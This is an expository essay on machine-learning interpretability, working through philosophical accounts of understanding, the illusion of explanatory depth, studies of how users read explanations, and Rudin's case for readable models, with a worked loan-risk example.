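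The philosopher Henk de Regt sets a different test. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022) summarises it as the idea that a person who understands a theory can see what it implies without working through the full derivation. Someone who understands the loan model in this way can draw conclusions from it without calculating any probabilities. They can see that one late payment offsets $25,000 of income, because 0.5 is 25 times 0.02, so an applicant with two late payments and an income of $100,000 has the same risk as one with none and $50,000. Someone with a feel for the S-shaped curve will also expect another late payment to add the most percentage points when the risk is around 50%, and very few when it is already above 95%.

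A person can pass one test and fail the other. A clerk who types each case into a spreadsheet will answer any what-if question exactly, but may be surprised by every result, which would mean failing de Regt's test. A manager who has noticed the $25,000 trade-off but can't work with logarithms has good expectations but can't give exact answers. The what-if account could exclude the clerk by requiring that the person, not the spreadsheet, do the inferring. It would then need a limit on how much help from paper or a calculator is allowed, since few people can turn log-odds into probabilities in their heads.

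De Regt also holds that the standard of intelligibility depends on context. In the seventeenth century, physicists found a theory of mechanics intelligible only if it explained motion by contact between bodies. After Newton's success, action at a distance became the standard. An auditor and a rejected applicant may likewise apply different standards to the same equation without either being mistaken.

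Another kind of understanding, which philosophers call objectual understanding, is a grasp of how the parts of a subject relate to and depend on one another. Stephen Grimm's example is understanding the New York subway. Beisbart and Räz suggest that interpretability is about this kind of understanding, because people ask several sorts of questions about a model, and "why did it produce this output?" is only one of them. Someone might know that late payments raise the risk and that income lowers it, but lack objectual understanding because they don't realise that one can offset the other, or that a late payment changes a poorer applicant's probability more than a richer one's.

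Páez argues that understanding a single decision is a local case of understanding the whole model, because nobody can answer what-if questions about the decision without knowing something of the rest. This is true of the logistic model, where the applicant must take her income into account to say how two fewer late payments would change her probability. It is much less true of the purely linear equation with income and debt share. Ten points less debt share lowers every applicant's estimate by five points, so one coefficient is enough to answer every question about that predictor. How much of a model people have to understand to understand one of its decisions therefore depends on how strongly its predictors interact.

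### What a thing does and how it does it

In psychology, Tania Lombrozo and Daniel Wilkenfeld, whose work Páez discusses, distinguish functional from mechanistic understanding. This distinction cuts across the accounts above, and a person can have either kind of understanding without the other. A functional explanation appeals to a purpose, for example that an alarm clock beeps because its owner set it to wake her. A mechanistic explanation appeals to parts and processes, for example that the clock beeps because a circuit has closed between the buzzer and a power source.

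The loan model allows both kinds of explanation. It assigns a higher risk to people who have paid late because the lender built it to pick out likely defaulters, and because each late payment adds 0.5 to a sum that the S-shaped curve turns into a probability.

When Páez applies the distinction to opaque models, functional understanding comes to include both a model's purpose and the relation between its predictors and its decisions. A person can know one without the other. A new employee may know that a model is used for loans but not how income affects its estimate, and a statistician who receives the function without labels can describe how the inputs relate to the output without knowing that it concerns loans. Interpretability requires understanding this relation, and knowing the purpose is helpful background.

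For the logistic equation, the pattern and the mechanism almost coincide, since the formula that states the relationship is also the recipe for computing it. In a neural network they separate. An analyst can draw curves that show how its output responds to income and still know nothing about what the layers do. (In the later chapter, Páez denies that a neural network has a mechanism in the strict sense, because it is a piece of mathematics and no physical parts push on one another. The word here covers computational steps as well, so the objection is mostly about terminology.)

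People find functional thinking easier, and experiments by Lombrozo and Nicholas Gwynne suggest that they generalise more readily from it. Páez infers that users who think this way will more easily conclude that similar inputs produce similar decisions. They would be right about the loan equation, where small changes in income always cause small changes in risk, but a complicated network could produce different decisions for two applicants who look almost alike. Páez considers functional understanding too limited a goal, partly because a pattern that held in past data may not hold in new data. A separate dispute is whether people need to understand the mechanism if they can already predict the outputs.

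### Whether understanding has to be true

Knowledge has to be true, but understanding seems to allow errors that don't matter. Suppose a man believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. Duncan Pritchard concludes that the man doesn't understand why it burned down, and few would disagree. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly speaking false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse. The difference seems to be that Newton's errors are far too small to affect a bridge, whereas the man's error will lead him to buy stronger locks and leave the wiring as it is.

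Beisbart and Räz describe a dilemma: an account of a large neural network is either complete but too complicated for anyone to use, or simple but partly false. Rudin had already argued in 2019 that simple explanations are partly false, because nobody would need the original model if an explanation matched it perfectly. Beisbart and Räz offer one way out, requiring truth of explanations but not of understanding. People could then have a moderate understanding of a network through simplified models while they wait for a true explanation.

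Páez goes further and argues that true explanations of a deep network's outputs are unattainable. One reason he gives is that many settings of the parameters would predict equally well, so nobody can verify which of them produced an output. This seems mistaken, because the engineer who runs the network can read its actual parameters, even though the training data do not single out one set, as the Rashomon effect shows. People still lack a true account that they can follow, which is all that Beisbart and Räz's dilemma requires.

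In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) gives the fullest defence of useful falsehoods. Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method for explaining an opaque model's output for a single case. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the opaque model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients show which predictors mattered most near that case.

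The logistic loan model is not opaque, but it shows what such an approximation gets right and wrong. Take an applicant with two late payments and an income of $50,000, whose risk is 27%. Close to her values, the curve is nearly straight, and a linear approximation is:

risk (%) ≈ 27 + 10 × (L − 2) − 0.4 × (I − 50)

| Late payments | Income | Risk from the logistic model | Risk from the approximation |
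|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | 18% | 17% |
| 3 | $50,000 | 38% | 37% |
| 0 | $50,000 | 12% | 7% |
| 10 | $50,000 | 95% | 107% |
| 2 | $150,000 | 5% | −13% |

The statement "each late payment adds ten points" is false as a description of the model, which contains no such constant. An applicant can still use it to estimate very well what one more or one fewer late payment would do, though it is useless for someone with ten late payments.

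Fleisher compares explanations of this kind with the idealised models common in science. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted, yet learning it helps students understand gases better. Biologists explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with a model in which the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they remove distractions and make it easier to see that sharing pays off in the long run when others return the favour. Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME, whose linear models are simple enough to grasp. They also set the influence of unimportant predictors to zero, which shows the user what to ignore, and leave out real but irrelevant influences so that the interesting ones stand out.

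The opposing view is that such explanations are rationalisations. Boris Babic and co-authors, whom Fleisher quotes, argued in 2021 that these explanations leave people with a "false impression that we understand it better" and called the result "ersatz understanding". As Fleisher reconstructs the argument, the explaining model computes a different function from the original and sometimes gives different outputs, and anything with both defects probably provides no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts that the explaining model has both defects but rejects the last step, because the gas law has the same defects and still provides understanding.

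That reply answers the claim that a partly false explanation can never help, but it doesn't show that a given explanation does. Fleisher concedes that mere distortions can also make a model simpler, that LIME and SHAP may disagree about which predictors mattered most, and that successful uses may be rare at present. The comparison with physics is also generous, because physicists know under which conditions the gas law fails, while an applicant who receives a bar chart of her most important predictors has usually not learned how far from her own case it stops being accurate. Beisbart and Räz report Jonathan Kvanvig's condition that people can understand something through a false model if they are aware of where it goes wrong when they use it, which seems right here.

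An explanation can convince people and still be false. Suppose the lender's network relies on postcodes, but the explanation names late payments. The refused applicant believes it, pays on time for two years, and gets the same risk estimate as before. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between an explanation's plausibility to users and its faithfulness to the model. Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, like this one, can be dangerous because they give people a wrong picture of the system and lead them to trust the system without good reason.

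The what-if test separates the two kinds of falsehood. The linear approximation gives nearly correct answers about small changes, while the postcode network's false explanation gives wrong answers even about small changes. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski require correct answers. Páez objects that many what-if claims are impossible to verify. This is a fair point about the climate, since scientists can't rerun the last century without industry, but it is much weaker for a machine learning model, because anyone with access can change an input and run the model again. So it is reasonable to demand true answers over the range of cases a person cares about, while allowing the picture they use to derive those answers to be simplified and partly false.

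### Understanding that a person cannot put into words

On several of these accounts, the loan officer who has a sure feel for the model's outcomes but can't explain the model may well understand it. De Regt treats understanding as a skill. Ylikoski, in a passage that Páez quotes, calls it "a behavioral concept" because people judge someone's understanding by performance, and many different things in the head could produce the same performance. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) argued that people can have causal knowledge without putting it into words. As Páez explains, someone who has watched a mechanical model of the solar system may understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, yet be unable to explain it.

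Other accounts hold that understanding includes the ability to put what one understands into words. Alison Hills, whose view Fleisher draws on, holds that understanding why something is so involves being able to follow and give explanations of it. The definition of interpretability that includes articulation is consistent with her view.

An officer whose sense of the outcomes comes from thousands of ordinary applications may fail on an unusual one, such as an applicant with a very high income and nine late payments. In that case, the officer has a good memory for cases but little understanding of the rule behind them. If the officer also gets unusual cases right, and can say which change would turn a refusal into an approval, it is hard to deny that the officer understands the rule. But colleagues still can't check that understanding for errors, pass it on to a new employee, or notice that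 the officer has correctly picked up a pattern the lender ought to remove. A validator who writes "each late payment offsets $25,000 of income" gives them a claim they can quickly test. Putting understanding into words may therefore be less a part of understanding than of what makes one person's understanding useful to others.

The opposite case, stating a relationship without understanding it, is easier to judge. A trainee who recites "minus one, plus 0.5 L, minus 0.02 I" has fully stated how the predictors relate to the outcome. But if the trainee can't say whether a raise would help an applicant, or treats 0.5 as half a percentage point, they don't understand that relationship. Every account so far agrees, and Kuorikoski and Ylikoski say explicitly that memorising true statements is not enough.

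Experiments suggest that people can name the right factor without being able to use it. Páez describes a 2021 study by van der Waa and co-authors, who measured whether people could identify the factor that decided a system's advice and whether they could predict its advice in new situations. People who saw rules as explanations got better at identifying the factor but not at predicting the advice. People who saw only examples of how a change would have altered the advice did no better at either task than people who saw no explanation.

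In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) asked people to describe in their own words the cases that a model put in a given class. A decision set is a collection of if-then rules that each apply independently, whereas a rule in a decision list applies only if none of the earlier ones did. Participants wrote these descriptions faster and more accurately with decision sets than with other rule-based models designed to be readable.

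Suppose, for example, that a list of rules for loans begins "if there are two or more late payments, the risk is high; otherwise, if income is below $40,000, the risk is high". To describe correctly whom the second rule covers, a reader has to remember that it applies only to people with fewer than two late payments. In a long list, these unstated conditions accumulate. The form of a model thus affects how well people can describe it, even if they can read every line. Describing rules is still closer to the trainee's recital than to the validator's insight, since a careful reader can paraphrase a rule without seeing what follows from it.

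What people write or say is also only indirect evidence of what they believe. Researchers who study how people use technology call these beliefs a mental model, a person's picture of how a system works and how it will respond to what they do. People form mental models of everything they deal with, even without an explanation, and revise them as they go. A mental model can be vague, and parts of it can contradict one another without the person noticing, but trying to write it down can reveal these problems.

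### People overrate what they can explain

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed how large the surprise can be. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of who is most prone to the effect, describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, work. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They also rated their understanding of these items again.

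People rated their understanding of how devices work lower once they had tried to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since found it in children and in experts. One suggested reason is that people who can name a device's main parts feel that they know how it works, even though they know little about what happens inside each part. A list of a model's predictors could easily give people the same feeling about the model.

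*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers another explanation for the overconfidence. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know how to operate it, not how it uses radio waves. People may therefore start by rating their functional understanding, which is often quite good, and realize that the question was about the mechanism only when they have to write an explanation. If so, they are confused more about which kind of understanding they have than about how much. This confusion would still be worrying in a bank, where an employee who knows how to use a risk score could sincerely report understanding the model.

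In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in people who receive explanations of a machine learning model. Their model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees to estimate the risk of default on a loan from seven predictors. It was correct for about 83% of the loan requests it had not been trained on. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests at a time, each with its predicted risk. Red or blue shading, based on SHAP values, showed how far each entry had pushed the prediction above or below the average of 32%. Participants could also load new examples and make up applicants to see what the model would predict.

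Forty people took part with a moderator present, and another 107 did so online without one. After exploring the explanations, they wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model made its predictions. Next they answered eight questions. Six asked them to place an applicant's predicted risk in one of five bands, and two asked which of three applicants the model would rate highest or lowest. Finally they saw how they had done. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, with these average results:

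| When participants rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online participants feel that they understood more. But both groups did poorly on the eight questions, averaging 2.85 correct answers with a moderator and 2.66 online. Guessing would give about 1.9. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group had lowered their rating of their own understanding. The online group ended up rating its understanding lower than it had before seeing any explanation.

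The most telling drop was in the moderated group, where 48% lowered their rating after simply putting their understanding into words, although nobody had told them they were wrong. Online, only 25% did so, and the change was not statistically significant. Chromik and colleagues attribute the difference to effort, since online participants spent less than four minutes on the explanations, compared with almost ten in the moderated group, yet were more confident in their answers.

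The final drop is harder to interpret. Most people will lower their self-assessment after seeing a bad test score, whatever they believed before. The scale and the test also measured somewhat different things. Chromik and colleagues told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding the *relative* importance of the predictors, and only a 7 covered exact effects and interactions. But placing a risk in the right band requires a sense of the exact effects. A participant could know that credit history mattered most, honestly claim a 4, and still miss most of the questions.

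Comments from six participants who thought aloud as they worked show how a wrong mental model forms. They looked for rules that always hold and remembered striking cases. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another predictor was also involved. All six noticed interactions but often misjudged how much these mattered. Some assumed that a predictor must always shift the prediction in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it did not. Each shaded cell showed a correct SHAP value for one applicant, but participants made errors by applying those values to other applicants.

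Expertise helps, but not reliably. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, cites a study in which novices gained less from explanations than experts did and were more likely to feel illusory satisfaction. But in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and co-authors observed professionals making the same kind of mistake. Chromik and colleagues report that even data scientists and machine learning engineers took the charts of interpretability tools at face value and failed to use them to find problems with the data or the model. The charts led them to judge quickly when the task called for analysis. A lack of statistical training can't have been the cause, since these professionals could have explained what a coefficient is.

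Scientists may be as prone as anyone to overestimating how well they understand something. Ylikoski's *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that people often feel they understand something when they don't, and that scientific work does not automatically protect against this. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* plausibly predicts that the problem will grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get, because people tend to mistake what they can look up for what they know.

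Recent work has moved from documenting the illusion to preventing it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) looked beyond feature attributions such as SHAP values and found that people also read too much into explanations that are clear and easy to follow. They fill in what an explanation leaves unspecified and treat their additions as part of it. A clearer layout won't prevent this, because they already understand the explanation.

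*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes that designers list what an explanation conveys and what it leaves open, then add a second explanation to cover what users would otherwise guess. For the applicant with two late payments and $50,000, the first explanation might be that one more late payment would add about ten points to her risk. She may well assume that the same holds for other people, which the explanation leaves open. A second explanation could show that at $100,000 the third late payment would add only about six points. Interactive tools would let her discover this herself, but only if she thought to ask.

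## Models simple enough to read directly

Every explanation of an opaque model leaves something out, and a second explanation fills only some of the gaps. A lender can avoid this problem by choosing a model that people can read directly, like the two-predictor loan equation. The benefit depends on how much of the model people can understand, and the lender has to weigh it against any loss of accuracy.

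### Three levels of transparency

Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. A person might be able to read the whole model, read only its separate parts, or understand only the procedure that trained it.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an applicant's details and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. The loan equation is simulatable because it only requires a sum such as 20 − 10 + 15. A model is *decomposable* if every input, parameter and calculation has a meaning of its own. For example, a branching point in a decision tree might separate patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150 from the rest. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training process. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model leads to a single best set of coefficients, provided no predictor duplicates the others. Lipton points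 out that nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep neural network will work on a new problem.

A model can have one kind of transparency and lack the others. For example, a linear model might use a thousand engineered predictors, such as the logarithm of an applicant's card balance divided by the average balance in her postcode. Its training has a single best solution, so it is algorithmically transparent. But at five seconds per multiplication, a person would need well over an hour to compute one applicant's risk, and few people could say what the coefficient of that logarithm means. If the lender replaced the engineered predictors with a thousand plain ones, such as whether the applicant owns a car, the model would become decomposable but would take just as long to simulate. Anyone can follow a short tree with splits such as "V17 > 0.4" in seconds, but they won't understand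 what the splits mean unless they know what V17 measures.

Lipton also notes that a decision tree's size can mean the size of the whole tree or the length of the path followed for one prediction. If every path consists of ten yes-or-no questions, the tree can have 1,024 end points. A loan officer can trace one applicant's path in ten steps, but nobody will hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore doesn't consider any type of model inherently interpretable, including trees and rule lists.

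### What a person reads from each form

The simplest readable form is a *sparse* linear model, in which most coefficients are exactly zero. The lasso, a common training method, produces such models by penalising coefficients according to their size, which shrinks many of them to zero. People can read the remaining coefficients as in any linear model, and the zeros are also informative. If postcode has a coefficient of zero, an applicant knows that moving house would not by itself change her score.

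A scoring system is a sparse linear model whose coefficients are small whole numbers, so that people can add them up in their heads. Doctors have written hundreds of them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that a program called RiskSLIM learned from data. It estimates the risk that police will arrest someone again within three years of release from prison. A person gets one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record of arrests, one for any prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. Being 40 or older takes a point away. The total corresponds to a risk:

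| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old man with two prior arrests, neither of them under a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for his age. His score of 2 corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. With the same record, he would score 1 (50.0%) at age 30 and 0 (26.9%) at 45. The table follows the S-shaped curve of logistic regression, since the log-odds always equal the score minus 1. Each point therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.7, as two late payments do in the lender's model.

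The man can also see how crude the system is. If he left prison the day after his 25th birthday instead of the day before, his estimated risk would drop by 23 points, and then age would make no difference until he turned 40. Readers can also spot objectionable rules in a simple model without a special method. For example, a hand-made system from 1928 for predicting parole violations gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant.

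Good scoring systems are hard to find. Rudin reports that rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression tends to give inaccurate ones, and that a collaborator spent months trying to build one by hand. RiskSLIM instead searches for the whole-number points between −10 and 10 that minimise

average error + λ × number of predictors used

where λ (lambda) sets how much extra error the modeller accepts for a shorter list, and the error is the same measure that logistic regression minimises.

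A rule list replaces points with conditions, which the reader checks from the top until one applies. Rudin gives one from a program called CORELS, which predicts whether police will arrest someone within two years:

1. If the person is male and 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
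4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

If each arrest counts as an offence, the second rule applies to the 22-year-old, but if he were 30 the list would predict "no arrest". He can see why the model flagged him and what would have changed the result. The list also shows how predictors interact. A 19-year-old man gets the same prediction whatever his record, while for a 22-year-old a second offence changes the prediction. Unlike the scoring system, the list gives no degrees of risk, so a 24-year-old with three prior offences gets the same prediction as one with none.

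CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. A list of three rules that is wrong in 34% of cases would score 0.37 and be preferred to a list of ten rules that is wrong in 30%, which would score 0.40. A decision tree is like a rule list with branches. Each answer determines the next question, and each path ends in a prediction.

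Generalized additive models, like the pneumonia model that lowered the risk of asthmatic patients, have a curve for each predictor instead of a coefficient. With curves for p predictors and extra terms for selected pairs, the formula is:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p) + the sum of f_jk(x_j, x_k) over the selected pairs

Here β₀ is a constant, each f_j is a curve shown as a graph, and each f_jk is a surface usually shown as a coloured grid. To work out an applicant's risk, a loan officer reads the applicant's score from every curve and grid, adds the scores to β₀, and converts the total to a probability. The curve for income could fall steeply up to $60,000 and then level off, which no single coefficient can express. But if income also appears in a grid with late payments, its curve shows only part of its effect, and the reader has to add the part from the grid.

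### How much a reader can take in

Rudin justifies sparsity with a well-known estimate that people can handle at most seven things at once, give or take two. Cowan's *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010) puts the limit for young adults lower, at three to five meaningful items. A person can add up twenty terms one at a time, so neither figure limits the number of predictors. Interactions are harder because the reader has to consider all the predictors involved at once.

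Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested how many interacting variables people can manage. In lending, for example, there would be a two-way interaction if late payments mattered more for poorer applicants. It would become three-way if this difference were larger among tenants than among homeowners, and four-way if that contrast also depended on age. According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), the participants were 30 academics, who saw bar graphs of interactions and completed a description of each. They were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" about the four-way problems. With five-way interactions, they did no better than chance.

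The experiment's participants were used to reading data, so most applicants and many bank employees can probably handle fewer variables. The experiment is most directly relevant to decision trees. A path with five conditions can express a five-way interaction, but someone following it for one applicant only has to check one condition at a time. A person can therefore work out a tree's predictions perfectly and still be unable to understand or state how its predictors jointly relate to the outcome. An additive model with pairwise terms avoids this problem because each term involves at most two predictors.

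The shape of a relationship also affects how easily people understand it. In function-learning experiments, psychologists show people one value at a time, ask them to guess the value that goes with it, and then reveal the answer. People learn rising straight lines most easily and have more trouble with curves and with predictors that interact. Readers of an additive model can see the curve on the page instead of having to learn it from examples, but once they look away, they may well remember a bent curve as a straight line.

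Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, measured what makes written formulas hard. They generated 1,000 formulas at random and collected 334 responses to an online survey, each with eight multiple-choice questions. Some questions asked for a formula's output. For (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14), with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, the right choice was −41. Others asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it can become negative. Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence and fitted a linear model to the result:

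interpretability (%) = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × non-arithmetic operations nested directly in one another

Size counts every variable, constant and operation. Adding another variable to a formula lowers the predicted score by 0.9 points, while taking a cosine lowers it by 4.1, or by 8.6 if the cosine is applied directly to a square root. The model accounts for only about half of the variation in the scores, and it doesn't measure decomposability in Lipton's full sense because the variables had no meaning. But the results suggest that counting terms is a poor way to judge how readable a formula is. They also support printing a table of risks under a scoring system, so that readers don't have to calculate the exponential in the S-shaped curve.

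### Experiments with tables, trees and rules

The same model can be presented in several formats, and some are easier to read than others. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared four: decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in a grid; trees with two branches at each point; ordinary if-then rules; and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several predictors in a weighted sum. Users solved credit-scoring problems with each format. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, which they also voted the easiest to use. This may be because a grid lets the reader go straight to the right cell. But tables quickly become unwieldy, since ten yes-or-no predictors already allow 1,024 combinations.

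Putting rules in a fixed order can also make a model harder to use correctly. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) describes a survey sent to 70 undergraduates, who had to understand a model and use it to predict two cases. They were least accurate with a rule list joined by "else if" and most accurate with two kinds of unordered rule set. The paper attributes the poor result to the ordering, but the models also differed in length, so the survey can't show that ordering was the cause.

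Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, dealt with that weakness by writing the rules themselves and changing one or two features at a time. The rules described which meals or medicines suited various aliens, to stop people from relying on what they already knew. Participants had to choose a recommendation (simulation), check a given one (verification), or say whether changing one observation would change the recommendation (a counterfactual question). The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments but kept only the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take too long over an answer.

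Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took, and each new concept that combined several conditions added about six. Repeating a condition in more lines had no clear effect. Most surprisingly, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a combined concept stayed spelled out inside the rules than when it was named and defined separately. Tidying up a rule set by defining "high-risk borrower" once at the top could therefore make it slower to use. Lage and colleagues suggest that named concepts may make the rules harder to scan.

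None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. This is only weak evidence that complexity is harmless, because the instructions told participants to put accuracy before speed and the practice questions had already removed the people who struggled most. Counterfactual questions took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions and produced more errors. An applicant who can follow the rules that led to her refusal may therefore still have trouble seeing what would have reversed it.

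### Rudin's argument against opaque models

Rudin argues that organisations should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, when a readable model would do as well. Rudin's first reason is that no explanation matches an opaque model in every case. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a judge who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the explanation. Rudin concludes that the judge can't trust the model either. This goes too far, because the judge's colleagues could test the model without the explanation, by comparing its predictions with what happened.

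Rudin's next premise is that people who make serious decisions need to see how a model works to use its output properly. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but many may not know to do so. Anyone who reads the scoring system's five conditions can see that the current crime is missing. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 5% of forms with five entries.

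Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful predictors. The three rules from CORELS had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. In a 2018 competition, FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it, but an additive model did just as well and won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the models and correcting the data improved it significantly.

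Rudin explains this by the Rashomon effect. When a large and varied set of models perform equally well, the set probably includes a simple one. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but Rudin does not claim that one always exists.

Readable models take more computing and expert time to build, and companies can't easily charge for a model that consists of three short rules. Rudin argues that the analyst's time matters less than the harm from a flawed model, and proposes a law against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

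COMPAS is weaker support for this case than it first appears. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that, judging by its documentation, people could interpret it if its owner published it. Its defects therefore count against secrecy and long forms, and a lender with a published neural network could fairly say that its model doesn't share them. The argument against complexity rests mainly on the premise about accuracy.

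### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Holte (1993), in *Very simple classification rules perform well on most commonly used datasets*, tested rules that use a single predictor on 16 datasets. On most of them, these rules were only a few percentage points less accurate than full decision trees. More recently, researchers writing in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, compared opaque and readable models on nearly 100 datasets. On almost 70% of them, a readable model was no less accurate than an opaque one. This supports Rudin's claim that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is not a general law, though the readable models were less accurate on about three datasets out of ten.

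How much predictive performance a simple model could lose depends on the measure. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It’s Just Not That Simple*, trained models to predict which Portuguese pupils would fail and which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. They assumed that schools could tutor only a quarter of pupils and that tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of houses. So besides overall accuracy, they measured precision, the share of correct picks among the quarter that the model scored highest.

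| | Pupils: accuracy | Pupils: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best opaque model | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Best readable model | 88% | 77% | 88% | 78% |
| Baseline that ignores the predictors | 77% | 20% | 75% | 20% |

The readable models were about one percentage point less accurate overall in both cases. But for the houses, the gap in precision was seven points, so the readable model would waste about 70 more inspections in every thousand. This gap barely affects overall accuracy because most houses are easy to classify, as the baseline shows. The kind of report Rudin wants from organisations would need to use the measure that fits the decision.

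The largest recent comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 methods, all readable, on 216 real datasets, with more than 700,000 training runs. It included no opaque model, so it can't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by switching from one, though it cites an earlier study by Kruschel and co-authors that found strong evidence against a trade-off for additive models. For predicting quantities, such as prices, two methods usually did best: explainable boosting machines, a modern kind of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. For predicting one of two classes, such as default or repayment, no method was reliably best, and the characteristics of a dataset gave little guidance about which to choose.

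A lender would therefore have to try several methods, and Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce small models took much longer to train. This fits Rudin's admission that readable models take more work. A harder problem for Rudin's case is that the most accurate methods are not always simulatable, the strongest sense of readable. Billa and colleagues class explainable boosting machines as only decomposable. They class symbolic regression as simulatable, but the survey by Virgolin and colleagues suggests that many readers could not follow a formula with a few nested functions. Billa and colleagues measured readability by proxies such as tree size rather than by asking people to read the models.

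Benchmarks also leave out what happens after someone reads a model. In Rudin's New York project, most of the improvement came from using readable models to find mistakes in the data, which a comparison on a fixed dataset can't capture. Fazelpour similarly argues in *Disciplining deliberation* that a formal trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability does not directly imply a conflict between the values behind them. A hospital with a slightly less accurate model may still make better decisions if its doctors understand the model well enough to notice when to overrule it.

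### Whether people find these models clearer

Bell and colleagues tested that assumption with 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Each person saw one readable model, either a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram, and one opaque model, a random forest with or without SHAP values. For each model, they predicted its output for one pupil or house, named the predictor that mattered most overall, and rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

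People's performance on both tasks did not differ significantly between readable and opaque models, and participants rated the readable ones as more confusing. In the education study, people predicted outputs best with the random forest shown without SHAP values, the model they had the least information about. They were worst at identifying the most important predictor when they used decision trees. Many chose the predictor at the top of the diagram, although the instructions included a ranking that showed a different one was most important.

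The study is weaker evidence against readable models than these results suggest. Even people given the opaque model saw the ranking of predictors. A teacher who learns that past failures matter most can guess that a pupil with several of them will fail again, without knowing how the model combines its predictors. Each person made one prediction per model, and with 160 answers on each side the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Bell and colleagues also admit that the second task confused people, because it showed them a single case but asked about the whole model. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors, by contrast, people found opaque models harder to simulate.

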